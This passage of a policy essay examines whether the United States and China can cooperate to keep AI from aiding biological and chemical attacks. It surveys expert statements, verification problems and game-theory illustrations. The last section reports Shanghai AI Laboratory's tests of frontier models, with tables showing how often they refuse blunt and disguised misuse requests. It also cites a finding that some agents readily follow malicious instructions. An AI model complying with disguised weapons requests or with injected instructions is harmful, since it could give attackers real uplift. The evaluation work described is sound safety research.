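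**Cai Cuihong** of Fudan University sets the clearest conditions. Cai (2026), in *Shared safety responsibility*, wants cooperation to follow three principles:

- **Reciprocity.** Both countries would exchange testing methods and reports of incidents, and neither would write standards for the other to obey.
- **Boundaries.** They would concentrate on high-risk problems and would not use safety as an excuse to restrict open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange.
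- **Openness.** Developing countries would help to make the rules and share the benefits.

Cai's list of high-risk problems includes cyberattacks, fraud, loss of control and nuclear command, but not biological or chemical misuse. A clause on pathogens would fit her principles as long as it was narrow and applied equally to both countries. Verifying compliance would be harder, because she rejects "intrusive audits of model weights, training data or core engineering parameters". If a developer said it had removed dangerous biological data from its training set, foreign inspectors could not examine the set to confirm it.

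**Fu Ying**, the former vice minister who signed three of the scientists' statements on red lines, argues that safety should rise above geopolitics. In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, Fu (2025) recalled telling Henry Kissinger in 2019 that people could probably keep AI under control if China, the United States and everyone else worked together, but that machines would be more likely to gain the upper hand if countries stayed at odds. She blamed American efforts to block Chinese technology for souring relations. She also defended open-source AI, saying it carries risks but helps people find flaws sooner. A year later, at the Munich Security Conference, she called for cooperation on catastrophic AI risks.

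The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), one of the country's oldest foreign-policy think tanks, published a similar appeal during the May summit. According to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, CICIR warned that loss of control over AI could cause security problems in several fields, including biology, and argued that only China and the United States could lead the world towards effective rules. The appeal supports cooperation in general more than limits on terrorists, since CICIR's example begins with AI escaping control.

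CICIR does not always write this way. Three weeks later, Li Yan, who directs the CICIR president's office, wrote about Anthropic's decision to give its Mythos model only to selected users, for fear of misuse. *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026) treats the decision mainly as an attempt to preserve American dominance through "an exclusive AI club". Limits on access are also one of the main ways to keep dangerous biological abilities from terrorists. If China's foreign-policy specialists see such limits as a way to exclude China, a shared fear of terrorists may not be enough to make the limits acceptable.

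Researchers at the Fudan centre where Cai is deputy director come closest to making the argument in its usual form. CGAIG's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) lists biological weapons development among the possible uses of advanced models and says both countries have a national security interest in stopping terrorists and criminals. The researchers also noticed that this subject is useful to diplomats. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent moved attention away from what the two governments might do to each other when he said that talks would aim to keep powerful models from non-state actors.

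None of these scholars speaks for the government, but their statements show that a Chinese official who wanted an agreement on biological misuse would find respectable support at home. They have said much less about chemical weapons, although Jiang (2026), in *AI Side Events at the Munich Security Conference*, reported shared concern there about nuclear, biological and chemical threats from non-state actors.

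### The argument in the West

Western supporters mostly agree with Xiao that the two countries should start small, but many of them want something looser than an agreement. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce risks for its own security, whatever the other did, and they would exchange information about threats and testing. He treats a binding agreement as a bonus.

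He thinks dialogue can be useful without trust. An American official cannot simply believe a Chinese counterpart who claims to take a risk seriously, but in a long technical conversation the official can often tell whether the other side has thought hard about the problem and tried to build safeguards. That judgment, combined with an analysis of China's interests, helps predict what China will do.

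Sheehan also accepts that some exchanges would help a rival. For example, he thinks the United States should probably want even its adversaries to use a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. But he would walk away if Chinese officials offered safety measures only in return for more chips. Xiao, by contrast, hopes for a pause in new restrictions around the talks. Both favour dialogue, but a dispute over chips could end it before anyone discussed pathogens.

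To limit what each country gives away, Knight and Singer suggest that experts discuss how to test models but keep their most revealing methods and results to themselves. The experts might compare safety rules for laboratory uplift studies, but they would not exchange the prompts that got dangerous answers or the biological knowledge that made those answers dangerous.

Others have proposed more concrete arrangements. In *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, an interview from before the May summit, Hass and Chan discussed non-binding guidelines on AI help with chemical and biological misuse, limited sharing of information about attempted misuse, and an emergency hotline. Chan said none of this required broad trust. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) also want the two countries to discuss weapons-related misuse, but would keep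 export controls and open-source policy out of the talks. That would avoid two of the worst disputes, but it would also leave out open-source models, whose safeguards are the easiest for users to remove.

Goldsmith takes the opposite view in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, which focuses on open biological models. He argues that no government benefits if these models spread unchecked, even if some governments run secret weapons programmes. This probably holds for misuse by terrorists, but a government with such a programme might resist any rule that brought inspectors to its laboratories.

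Some Americans support talks for more competitive reasons. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes the former diplomat Jeannette Chu, who describes talks as a form of self-preservation that would show Washington where Chinese AI is going. She also asks how the United States could otherwise understand where China is vulnerable, "much less how to exploit it". Remarks like these may persuade sceptics in Washington, but they also give Chinese officials a reason to say less.

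### What experts from both countries have signed

Some American and Chinese biosecurity experts have already agreed on a list of measures. In November 2025, academics, company representatives and staff of non-governmental organisations from both countries met in Beijing for an unofficial, or Track 2, dialogue. The organisers were the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA). The co-chairs later signed a joint statement: Jaime Yassif, then an NTI vice president, and Dai Huaicheng, CACDA's secretary-general. According to NTI, they asked the international community to do seven things:

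1. Make it a shared priority to stop non-state actors from misusing modern biology.
2. Assess new biological risks together, including those from AI, and develop practical solutions.
3. Invest in biosecurity, including technical safeguards for AI used in the life sciences.
4. Pursue mandatory screening of both orders and customers for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids, in line with each country's laws.
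5. Support experts in writing common standards for the oversight of research that could also help an attacker.
6. Create national and international rules against "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, which the signatories said nobody should ever create.
7. Train future biosecurity specialists through exchanges, workshops and further dialogue.

The fourth request is the most useful to a negotiator because it names a specific, compulsory measure. The sixth is the most absolute. Yassif and Dai asked for "technical guardrails" on AI itself but didn't say what a model should refuse to do, who should test it or whether its developer may release it openly.

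They also left out chemical weapons, secret state programmes, the BWC and any way to check compliance. These gaps may help explain how they reached agreement. Each side could discuss terrorists without accusing the other, whereas a paragraph on state laboratories would have raised the subject on which the two governments trust each other least. The statement is still a real agreement on useful measures, but only two people signed it, and neither could commit a government.

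A larger group produced a more detailed text for the BWC meetings in December 2025. INHR, a non-profit with offices in the United States and Switzerland, organised the group. INHR also runs a dialogue on military AI with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank. The dialogue includes retired generals, diplomats and technical specialists from 13 countries, among them China, the United States, Russia and India. A working group had been discussing AI and biotechnology since May 2024.

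INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) lists 14 endorsing organisations, including INHR itself. Four are Chinese or partly Chinese: Tianjin University's biosafety centre, Concordia AI, the Horizon Insights Center and a plant science laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The American endorsers include the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, Sentinel Bio and the Council on Strategic Risks. The others include St Petersburg State University, the United Services Institution of India and groups from Britain, Poland, Guinea and Switzerland. CNAS experts helped draft the paper, but CNAS does not endorse such documents.

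The endorsers limited the 20 recommendations to harms that could have a global impact. They covered both general-purpose models and biological AI models, and went well beyond the NTI and CACDA statement in several areas:

- **Testing.** Governments should make safety evaluations for the most serious risks a regular requirement and decide what happens when a model fails. They should build their own capacity to probe models, using safe substitutes where a real experiment could create a dangerous organism.
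- **Open models.** Governments should consider when to restrict access to a model's weights, code or training data, for example if developers trained it on large amounts of sensitive biological data.
- **Physical controls.** Screening rules should cover companies that make nucleic acids, their customers and the makers of desktop machines that produce them.
- **International work.** Each country should name an official contact for AI and biological risks and share information about threats. Countries should also consider a scientific body to advise the members of the BWC, and explore international agreements.

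The passage on open models is especially valuable because Chinese organisations endorsed it despite China's strong official support for openness. But the endorsers asked governments only to consider limits on open models, which is much easier to support than a ban on releasing a particular model. The heading of the international section mentions chemical threats, but the text below it covers only biology.

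**The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines** show that an expert text with Chinese origins can attract international collaboration. They grew out of a code of conduct that scholars at Tianjin University drafted and that China and Pakistan submitted to a BWC conference in 2016. Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of more than 140 science academies, then reworked it with scientists from over 20 countries. The InterAcademy Partnership (2022) says they did this "in close liaison" with the US State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry.

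The result was a set of ten principles on ethics, law, responsible research, research participants, risk management, training, publication, public engagement, institutions and international cooperation. Under these principles, scientists should consider possible misuse at every stage of their work and weigh the benefits of publishing a finding against the harm it might do. China's ambassador to the UN sent the text to the secretary-general on his government's instructions and asked that it be circulated to all members (Zhang, 2021, *Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China*).

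The Tianjin guidelines are voluntary and do not mention AI. Supporters wanted BWC members to endorse them in November 2022. The InterAcademy Partnership explained that endorsement mattered because similar guidelines for chemists had spread quickly after 2015 with the OPCW's backing. When INHR's working group cited the Tianjin guidelines as a precedent in 2025, it still named only the InterAcademy Partnership as an endorser.

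Even so, in the Tianjin process Chinese and American scientists wrote a common text on misuse, both governments followed the work, and Beijing then promoted the result as its own diplomatic initiative. The later statements have not achieved this. A text on AI and biology that began in a similar way might be easier for China to accept than one that came from Washington.

### Epistemic communities and Pugwash

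Political scientists have a theory about how such networks influence governments. In 1992 Peter Haas described "epistemic communities", groups of professionals whom others recognise as experts on a problem and who agree on values, on what causes the problem, on how to judge whether a claim is true, and on the kind of policy that would help. Members can come from different countries and disciplines.

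In Haas's account, these groups matter most when leaders are uncertain. A leader who does not understand a new danger cannot easily tell what is in the national interest, and so turns to experts. The experts explain the causes, suggest solutions and sometimes take government jobs. If experts in several countries understand the danger in the same way, their governments may come to want compatible policies. Haas saw this in the Mediterranean, where countries whose environmental scientists had gained influence at home tended to support stronger controls on pollution.

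Emanuel Adler applied the idea to nuclear weapons. He argued that American strategists and scientists worked out the principles of arms control in the late 1950s and early 1960s and then persuaded their own government. The ideas also reached Soviet experts, partly through private meetings, and helped lead to the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles.

Chinese and American AI specialists have some of the features Haas described. China Focus's *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) argues that their joint research grew even as cooperation between the governments broke down, and mentions a shared glossary from talks between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. CISS (2026) reports that more than 40 people attended the fourteenth round of those talks in February 2026, and that they worked on defining "loss of control" and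 discussed misuse by non-state actors.

The experts are further from agreeing on how to judge a claim that a model is safe, because Chinese and American tests differ and each side could doubt the other's evidence. The experts also have limited power. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap," in which companies and universities know most about advanced AI but governments make the decisions.

The Pugwash conferences are the best-known attempt to bridge a similar gap. In 1957, two years after Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell warned about nuclear war, 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War, including the Chinese physicist Zhou Peiyuan, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. They attended as individuals, which let them discuss ideas that their governments were not ready to propose. The meetings continued for decades.

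Their work on nuclear tests shows both what this could achieve and its limits. Governments disagreed about how to detect secret underground explosions. In 1962 American and Soviet participants suggested sealed, automatic earthquake sensors, which would reduce the need for foreign inspectors. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea and offered to accept a few sensors and two or three inspections a year, but the United States wanted more inspections. The governments gave up on a complete ban and in 1963 prohibited tests everywhere except underground, where cheating was hardest to detect.

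Pugwash scientists also studied biological and chemical weapons long before the BWC and CWC existed, and they shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for their efforts against nuclear arms. Their influence is hard to separate from other causes. The Cuban missile crisis, for example, gave leaders a powerful reason to negotiate in 1963 whatever the scientists said.

Contacts between scientists could not make governments keep their promises. The Soviet Union signed the BWC in 1972 and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Friendly relations between scientists did not reveal this in time, and the treaty had no inspectors. Expert networks on AI can help governments find a workable rule and understand each other's reasons for accepting it, but governments would still need their own evidence that the other side was complying.

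### An illustration with two countries

Suppose two countries must each choose whether to restrict a dangerous biological capability in their AI models. This example shows how fear and trust affect that choice. The numbers below are invented, and higher ones are better for the country making the choice.

| | The other country restricts | The other country does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrict** | 3 | 0 |
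| **Do not restrict** | 2 | 1 |

Both countries do best if both restrict their models, because that makes it hardest for terrorists to get help. If only one does, it gets a payoff of 0, since its companies lose business while attackers use the other country's models. The other country gets 2, because its companies gain an advantage but someone may use one of their models to start a pandemic that also kills its own people.

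Let *p* be the chance that the other country restricts. The average result of restricting is 3*p*, because the country gets 3 if the other also restricts and nothing if it does not. The average result of not restricting is 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restricting is therefore at least as good whenever the other country is at least 50% likely to restrict. At 40% it is worse, with an average of 1.2 against 1.4, even though both countries would prefer that both restrict.

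Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each player will cooperate if sufficiently assured that the other will. Suppose instead that leaving models unrestricted while the other country restricts is worth 4 rather than 2, perhaps because the commercial or military advantage is very large. The average result of not restricting is then 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*. This is always 1 more than the 3*p* from restricting, so each country does better by not restricting, even if the other is certain to restrict. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, although both would do better if both cooperated than if neither did.

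Shared fear can move the countries from the second situation to the first. A government that takes the danger of a pandemic seriously will put a lower value on an advantage that makes one more likely, perhaps 2 instead of 4. It still needs to believe that the other country will probably restrict too. This limited kind of trust could come from published rules, test results or inspections as well as from friendly relations.

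Some measures depend less on the other country acting. ChinaTalk distinguishes "contingent" cooperation, which works only if both sides act, from "demonstrated" cooperation, in which each country does something useful for its own reasons and shows the other that it has. Its example of demonstrated cooperation is DNA screening. If China screened orders and the United States did not, China would still make an attack somewhat harder. In the table, restricting alone might then be worth 1.5 instead of 0. Restricting would be the better choice whatever the other country did, as long as the advantage of holding out stayed at 2.

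Limits on open-weight models are closer to the original table, because a country that stopped its own developers from releasing a dangerous model would gain little if anyone could download an equally capable one from the other country. Fear of a pandemic might persuade both governments that such limits are worthwhile, but each would want good evidence that the other would apply them.

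## The case that Chinese statements are a weak basis for an agreement

American sceptics doubt that a Chinese promise would make an attack with an engineered pathogen less likely, though they accept that such an attack could kill people in both countries. They question the Chinese government's motives, the authority of the people who issue warnings about AI, the meaning of the word "safety" in Chinese policy, and China's own record on biological weapons. Chinese officials have similar doubts about Washington.

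### Good faith and the fear of falling behind

Before the May 2026 summit in Beijing, Chris McGuire predicted in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China would not negotiate on AI safety in good faith. McGuire works at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and led US-China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden. He thinks that keeping AI-made biological weapons from terrorists will eventually require cooperation. But he believes Chinese leaders worry much more about falling behind the United States, and see safety talks as a way to get the technology they need to catch up.

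His main evidence is the only official AI dialogue held under Biden, in 2024. He writes that the United States sent technical experts to describe the greatest shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about export controls on chips. He sees the same attitude in China's approach to arms control, which leading Chinese military strategists have called a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. China also has not had an experience like the Cuban missile crisis, which he credits with making American and Soviet leaders serious about limits.

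McGuire therefore wants talks that cover only safety, combined with "maximum pressure" through tighter export controls. He put the American lead at eight months and estimated that stricter controls could extend it to 18 or 24. He argues that China would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it, and would accept limits on Chinese AI too. He prefers this to loosening the controls and trusting China, or waiting for a disaster to persuade China.

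McGuire writes that China had long sought such a dialogue, but Julian Gewirtz, once the National Security Council's senior director for China, told ChinaTalk that the Biden administration had to push for the talks and that Beijing at first responded coldly. Chinese officials may have changed their minds, but if they needed persuading, they probably did not see the talks as a promising way to get chips. Gewirtz also said that Chinese regulators have stopped AI companies from buying Nvidia chips the companies want, for fear of giving Washington leverage.

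McGuire's claims about compliance are also in tension. He says that any agreement would be impossible to verify, but also that a weaker China would comply because it would fear that superior American AI could catch it cheating. If better AI could detect cheating, some verification would be possible; otherwise, a larger American lead would give China little reason to comply.

The comparison with the Cuban missile crisis is less convincing for biological and chemical weapons than for AI in general. Japan carried out large-scale biological attacks on China during the Second World War, as NTI notes, and left behind chemical weapons that still have to be dug up and destroyed. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said at its press conference on 7 September 2026 that senior OPCW officials and diplomats had inspected that work in Jilin province around the start of the month. China has its own reasons to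 want these weapons gone, but this does not show that it would keep an agreement about AI.

McGuire's case is strongest against limits that would stop China from catching up. Screening DNA orders would not do that, and he gives little reason to think China would refuse it.

Matt Sheehan raised a more basic doubt in the ChinaTalk conversation. He suggested, calling the idea "half-baked", that Americans see their country as a target for foreign terrorists, while Chinese leaders associate terrorism with one ethnic group at home and fear the US government most. Gewirtz disagreed. He thought the Party planned for catastrophe more than any other regime he knew, and that it had worried less about AI and weapons because it doubted that AI added much to what attackers could already do.

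Good evidence of uplift could change Chinese officials' minds if Gewirtz is right, but it would have less effect if Sheehan is right, because the officials would still not expect foreign terrorists to attack China. Public statements are a poor guide to who is right, since the Chinese authorities tightly restrict public discussion of terrorism.

### Who could commit the state

Even if Chinese scientists are sincere, they cannot make promises for their government, and the people who worry about catastrophe have less power than the security and industrial ministries. Expert meetings do not solve this problem. NTI and CACDA (2026) reported "significant agreement" on biological risks in their unofficial talks, but neither organisation can direct a Chinese regulator or laboratory.

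China's arrangements for the BWC add a practical difficulty. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) lists nine bodies that coordinate China's work on the treaty, including the foreign, defence and public security ministries. The list, which may be incomplete, does not include the CAC or the industry ministry. The diplomats who would negotiate about biological weapons therefore work in a different part of the government from the regulators who oversaw TC260's warning and can keep a model off the market. This separation may help explain why the foreign ministry's spokesperson did not repeat the warning when a reporter asked about it.

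The balance of power could change. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that China regulated the internet in three stages, which he called "control, harness, govern". Officials first brought online speech under control, then promoted the internet throughout the economy, and later dealt with issues such as data protection and monopoly. He thinks AI is just entering the third stage, and cites the rules on human-like AI that China finalised in April 2026, which address addiction and harm to minors. Rules on dangerous capabilities could come next, but officials can already see addiction, while an AI-assisted biological attack is still hypothetical.

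### What officials count as unsafe

Alex Colville, writing for the China Media Project, criticises what Chinese companies have to test. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 requires them to keep at least 2,000 test questions and update them every month. A set of sample questions, partly written by a body central to drafting the standard, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Colville asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Two gave none and praised government policy instead, while the third recommended some but also praised official efforts.

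The sample questions also suggest that academic research or public art could count as "terrorism and extremism". This is a serious problem for any agreement on terrorist misuse. If the two governments promised to share information about terrorists who used AI, Chinese officials might ask an American company for the records of a Uyghur activist.

Negotiators could avoid much of this by defining misuse by what someone does, such as trying to make a nerve agent, instead of by who they are. The BWC and CWC already define the weapons they ban without mentioning anyone's politics.

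In *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Daniel Remler (2026) goes further. He describes China's system for governing AI as "an instrument of political control" and calls the case for cooperation "willfully ignorant" of how the Party uses AI safety. As evidence, he cites entries in TC260's second framework on threats to the social order and to supply chains. His description does not account for the passage in the same framework about terrorists acquiring weapons knowledge, which has little to do with protecting the Party from criticism.

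### The allegations about Chinese biological weapons

Remler raises the concern that China may be secretly developing biological weapons, which would make it awkward to negotiate limits on biological misuse with its government. He reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6% on text questions about practical virology, against a human average of 22.6%. He accepts that such help may not matter to a state with China's scientific talent, but thinks AI could eventually make more dangerous experiments possible. His criticism of Chinese safeguards is about companies more than any state programme.

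For the allegations against the state itself, Remler relies on the American government. The U.S. State Department (2025) made three main claims in its annual report on compliance with arms control treaties, which covers 2024:

- **The old programme.** China had an offensive programme from the early 1950s to at least the late 1980s. It reportedly made weapons from ricin, botulinum toxins and the agents that cause anthrax, cholera, plague and tularemia. China has never declared the programme or two production sites, in Beijing and Lingbao, and the United States cannot tell whether it eliminated the programme.
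- **Toxin research.** In 2024 Chinese military medical institutions did research on toxins and biotechnology that could have uses in weapons. Chinese organisations have also directed military research on marine toxins, which China leaves out of its yearly declarations under the BWC.
- **AI.** China is probably capable of using publicly available AI tools to advance work related to biological weapons.

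The first claim is the most serious because, if it is true, China kept an offensive programme for some years after joining the BWC in November 1984. The toxin research is more ambiguous because scientists also study toxins to develop medicines and antidotes, and the BWC allows work with a protective or peaceful purpose. The claim about AI concerns what China could do, and any country with competent biologists could do the same.

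The State Department published little evidence for its concerns about recent Chinese research. It did not name the institutions or studies involved, and noted that further information might be available in classified form. It found Russia and North Korea "in violation" of the treaty, but said only that China's research "raises concerns".

Others have repeated the charges less carefully. Remler describes China's activities as "violating Article I" of the BWC. The Washington Times (2025) referred to China's "declared" offensive programme, although the State Department's complaint is that China never declared it. Remler also cites American agencies that think COVID-19 most likely came from a laboratory incident in Wuhan, but an accident there would be evidence of poor laboratory safety rather than of a weapons programme.

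China denies the allegations. The foreign ministry says that China has always met its obligations under the BWC and has submitted a declaration every year since 1989. When the State Department made similar charges in 2023, a defence ministry spokesperson called them "purely fabricated" (Zhang, 2023, *Chinese military opposes US' false accusations*). The foreign ministry told the United States to answer concerns about its own compliance, according to the Global Times (2023).

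Outsiders cannot easily weigh a flat denial against an accusation whose evidence is mostly secret. Private meetings might have helped, but The Washington Times (2021) reported that Chinese officials missed one in 2020, citing technical problems. The Washington Times (2022) reported that they then refused to meet for a second year in a row.

Chinese spokespeople have also made accusations. In March 2022 Zhao Lijian of the foreign ministry demanded that the United States disclose which viruses it stored in laboratories in Ukraine, and mentioned Fort Detrick, an American military site in Maryland. Fortune (2022) reported that the ministry gave no evidence for its claims. The White House replied that the United States does not develop or possess biological weapons anywhere. Andy Weber, a former American defence official quoted by PolitiFact, said an American programme had helped Ukraine's health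 ministry improve its public health laboratories since 2005.

China's complaint about the BWC has more substance. In 2020 the foreign ministry accused the United States of being the only country blocking a protocol to the convention, according to China Daily (2020). The United States did reject a draft in 2001 that would have created a system of inspections. China still calls for a verification mechanism, which is easy to do while other countries disagree about one. American negotiators could test China's position by asking whether it would let inspectors visit the institutes that study marine toxins.

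A government with a secret programme might resist inspections and also use shared test results to learn what information foreign models can provide. The allegations are therefore a stronger objection to an agreement that involves laboratories or sensitive results than to one about commercial models and DNA orders.

### Chinese distrust of American motives

Chinese officials suspect that Washington talks about safety to hold China back. At the September 2026 briefing, the CAC complained about export controls and false test reports. It also accused certain countries of using their advantage in training data to spread their own values, according to state television.

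Some American proposals give Chinese officials good reason for this suspicion. McGuire describes tighter chip controls as the way to a safety agreement, but their immediate effect would be to more than double the American lead. Remler writes that the most effective policies "degrade China's overall capacity to develop and use AI". He also attributes the most significant risks of Chinese AI to China's political system, which no technical safeguard could change. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that safer models would not satisfy Remler.

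American policy has also been inconsistent. Gewirtz recalled that Vice President Vance and other senior officials openly mocked AI safety and began to take it more seriously in 2026 only after Anthropic described what its Mythos model could do. Officials in Beijing may notice that Washington became interested in limits just after an American company moved ahead, even if the new evidence was a good reason to change course.

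The United States and China have a similar dispute over nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *How Can the U.S. Engage China in Arms Control?* (2026), which gives a Chinese perspective, says that Washington "never took Chinese concerns seriously". Each side therefore blames the other for the lack of progress. But Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Delegation to Meet Chinese Counterparts in Geneva* (2026) reports that the two countries planned to discuss nuclear weapons in Geneva in February 2026.

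The complaint about false test reports is harder to judge, because the CAC did not say which reports it meant. Reports from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that has tested several Chinese models, are one likely target. According to Remler, CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American models. CAISI also asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, and measured how far their answers repeated Party talking points.

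CAISI thus mixed security with politics, as Colville accuses Chinese regulators of doing. The consequences differ because CAISI published its results, whereas the CAC can keep a model off the market. Chinese researchers can also repeat CAISI's tests because the developers have released the models' weights.

Biological tests will be harder to settle this way, because testers must keep the most dangerous questions and answers secret. Remler wants the US Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. That is enough time to test a model on a set of exam questions, but not to run a laboratory study of uplift. A hasty finding about biology would probably confirm Chinese suspicions, even if it later proved correct.

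### Whether an agreement needs sincerity

Doubts about whether Chinese leaders mean what they say do not settle whether they would keep an agreement, although sceptics often treat such doubts as a reason to reject one. An insincere government may still comply if it expects violations to be detected.

The invented numbers from the earlier two-country example illustrate the difference. Each country gets 3 if both restrict their models and 1 if neither does. Suppose one government cares little about misuse and would get 4 by secretly leaving its models unrestricted while the other country restricts. Let *q* be the chance that the other country discovers this and drops its own restrictions, which leaves both with 1. Cheating then yields an average of 4(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 4 − 3*q*, which is less than 3 whenever *q* is more than one third. At a 50% chance of discovery, cheating yields 2.5, so even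 this government does better by complying.

A government that sincerely fears a pandemic, and so values the same advantage at only 2, would comply even without the threat of being caught. It would still want to check that the other country was complying, so verification is useful to sincere governments too.

The chance of discovering a violation depends on what the agreement covers. Foreign testers can download open-weight models, but a secret laboratory is much harder to find. INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, argues that the Biological Weapons Convention's lack of verification weakens detection and deterrence.

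Whoever discovers a violation also has to convince others. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test in 2020, according to the Washington Examiner's *US accuses China of secret nuclear testing*. The organisation that monitors nuclear tests had detected two very small seismic events in China in June 2020, but said it could not confidently determine their cause from that data alone. China called the accusation "entirely groundless" at its Foreign Ministry's press conference of 25 February 2026. Proving that a country had secretly trained a model on dangerous biological data would be even harder, because no comparable network of sensors exists for AI.

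### Telling sincere concern from cheap talk

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if it requires no sacrifice from the speaker and commits them to nothing. An observer learns very little from such a statement, because a government would make it whether or not it was worried.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that Chinese leaders seriously fear biological misuse. If worried leaders have a 90% chance of giving a general speech about AI safety, and unworried leaders an 80% chance, hearing the speech should raise the observer's estimate only to about 53%.

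Suppose we initially put the chance that Chinese leaders are worried about biological misuse at 50%. Suppose also that the Cyberspace Administration of China has a 30% chance of delaying a leading Chinese model for failing a biological test if leaders are worried, and a 3% chance if they are not. A delay should then raise our estimate to about 91%. If there is no delay, the estimate should fall only to about 42%, because even worried leaders may not have acted yet.

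The table lists evidence that would be more informative than another speech.

| Evidence | What it would cost China | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory biological tests that can delay a model's release | Time and sales for Chinese companies | TC260's guidance on weapons is voluntary |
| Technical experts at official talks, with no demand for chips | A chance to bargain over export controls | In 2024 China sent diplomats who complained about the controls, according to McGuire |
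| An instruction from Xi that names biological weapons | Ministries would have to act on it | Xi has spoken of misuse and loss of control in general terms |
| BWC declarations that cover marine toxins and the two old production sites | Difficult questions and possible pressure for inspections | China leaves them out, according to the State Department |

An observer would still have to ask why China had acted. A delay caused by politically sensitive answers would not be evidence that China fears pathogens. Leaders can have mixed motives, so Chinese diplomats who asked for chips might also be worried about terrorists.

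China can apply the same standard to the United States. Washington could publish biological test results for American and Chinese models side by side, or share a useful safety technique without asking for anything in return. Chinese officials would have more reason to trust either action than another American speech, because each would require the United States to give something up.

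## Do Chinese developers test for and limit dangerous capabilities?

Safety tests and delayed releases are better evidence of concern than a signed pledge because they cost developers money. Chinese organisations now test models for dangerous capabilities and publish many of their findings, but companies have rarely said that concerns about these capabilities delayed a release.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow and red lines

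Shanghai AI Laboratory, the government-backed institute that Zhou Bowen directs, wrote a framework with Concordia AI for managing the risks of the most advanced models. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory applied it to 18 Chinese, American and European models. The framework uses two kinds of line. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a danger that nobody should tolerate. Together they create three zones:

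- **Green:** developers can release the model as usual and keep monitoring it.
- **Yellow:** developers should strengthen the safeguards and control how they release the model.
- **Red:** developers should suspend development, release or both until they have reduced the risk.

The researchers set the lines by asking where people will use a model, who might misuse it and what it can do. For biology, they considered four kinds of attacker, from novices working at home to groups with hundreds of researchers. They expected novices to gain the most from help with failed laboratory procedures, because untrained people often lack practical skill.

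The laboratory used automated tests rather than experiments with people, which would have been needed to measure uplift directly. Automated tests are quicker but show only what a model knows and whether it refuses to share it. Two of the tests measure how well a model finds or fixes mistakes in ordinary laboratory procedures. A third, WMDP, uses multiple-choice questions as a proxy measure of knowledge relevant to weapons, and its creators removed the most sensitive material before publishing it. The last two measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests, some blunt and others written to resemble realistic misuse.

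The table gives the biological results for some of the models, in per cent. A higher score means more ability in the first three columns and safer behaviour in the last two.

| Model | Finding errors in procedures | Fixing procedures | WMDP biology | Refused blunt requests | Refused realistic requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 38.4 | 79.0 | 60.5 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 11.4 | 48.1 | 84.4 | 54.9 | 12.8 |
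| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.9 | 76.9 | 86.3 | 84.5 | 50.4 |
| Qwen-3-32b (Alibaba) | 18.9 | 63.0 | 83.4 | 35.7 | 19.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 30.3 | 73.2 | 87.1 | 89.9 | 95.6 |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 45.1 | 64.8 | 87.7 | 100 | 74.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 37.0 | 69.4 | 85.2 | 42.1 | 64.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405b (Meta) | 12.0 | 45.4 | 85.1 | 100 | 57.4 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (Mistral) | 14.7 | 47.2 | 79.4 | 66.3 | 18.0 |

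Chinese and Western models showed similar levels of knowledge, and DeepSeek-R1 was the best at fixing procedures. The two groups differed much more in their refusals, with the Chinese models refusing about 25% of the realistic biological requests on average and the Western models about 63%. The laboratory tested some models both with and without step-by-step reasoning, so these averages cover ten sets of results for Chinese models and eleven for Western ones.

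Open release does not explain this gap. Meta also let people download its Llama models, and the four in the study refused about 57% on average. Mistral's refused only 18%, so not every Western model did well.

The chemical results were similar. DeepSeek-V3 scored 77.2% on the chemical version of WMDP, against 43.3% for human experts, and refused only 3.3% of the blunt chemical requests. DeepSeek-R1 refused 18.5%. One of Meta's larger models refused only a little more, at 28.1%, while Meta's smallest model refused 92.7%.

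The comparisons with human experts are less reliable than they appear, because the WMDP baselines for biology and chemistry each come from two people who worked without reference materials. An attacker would have internet access, so a model that beats those experts would not necessarily add to what the attacker could already do.

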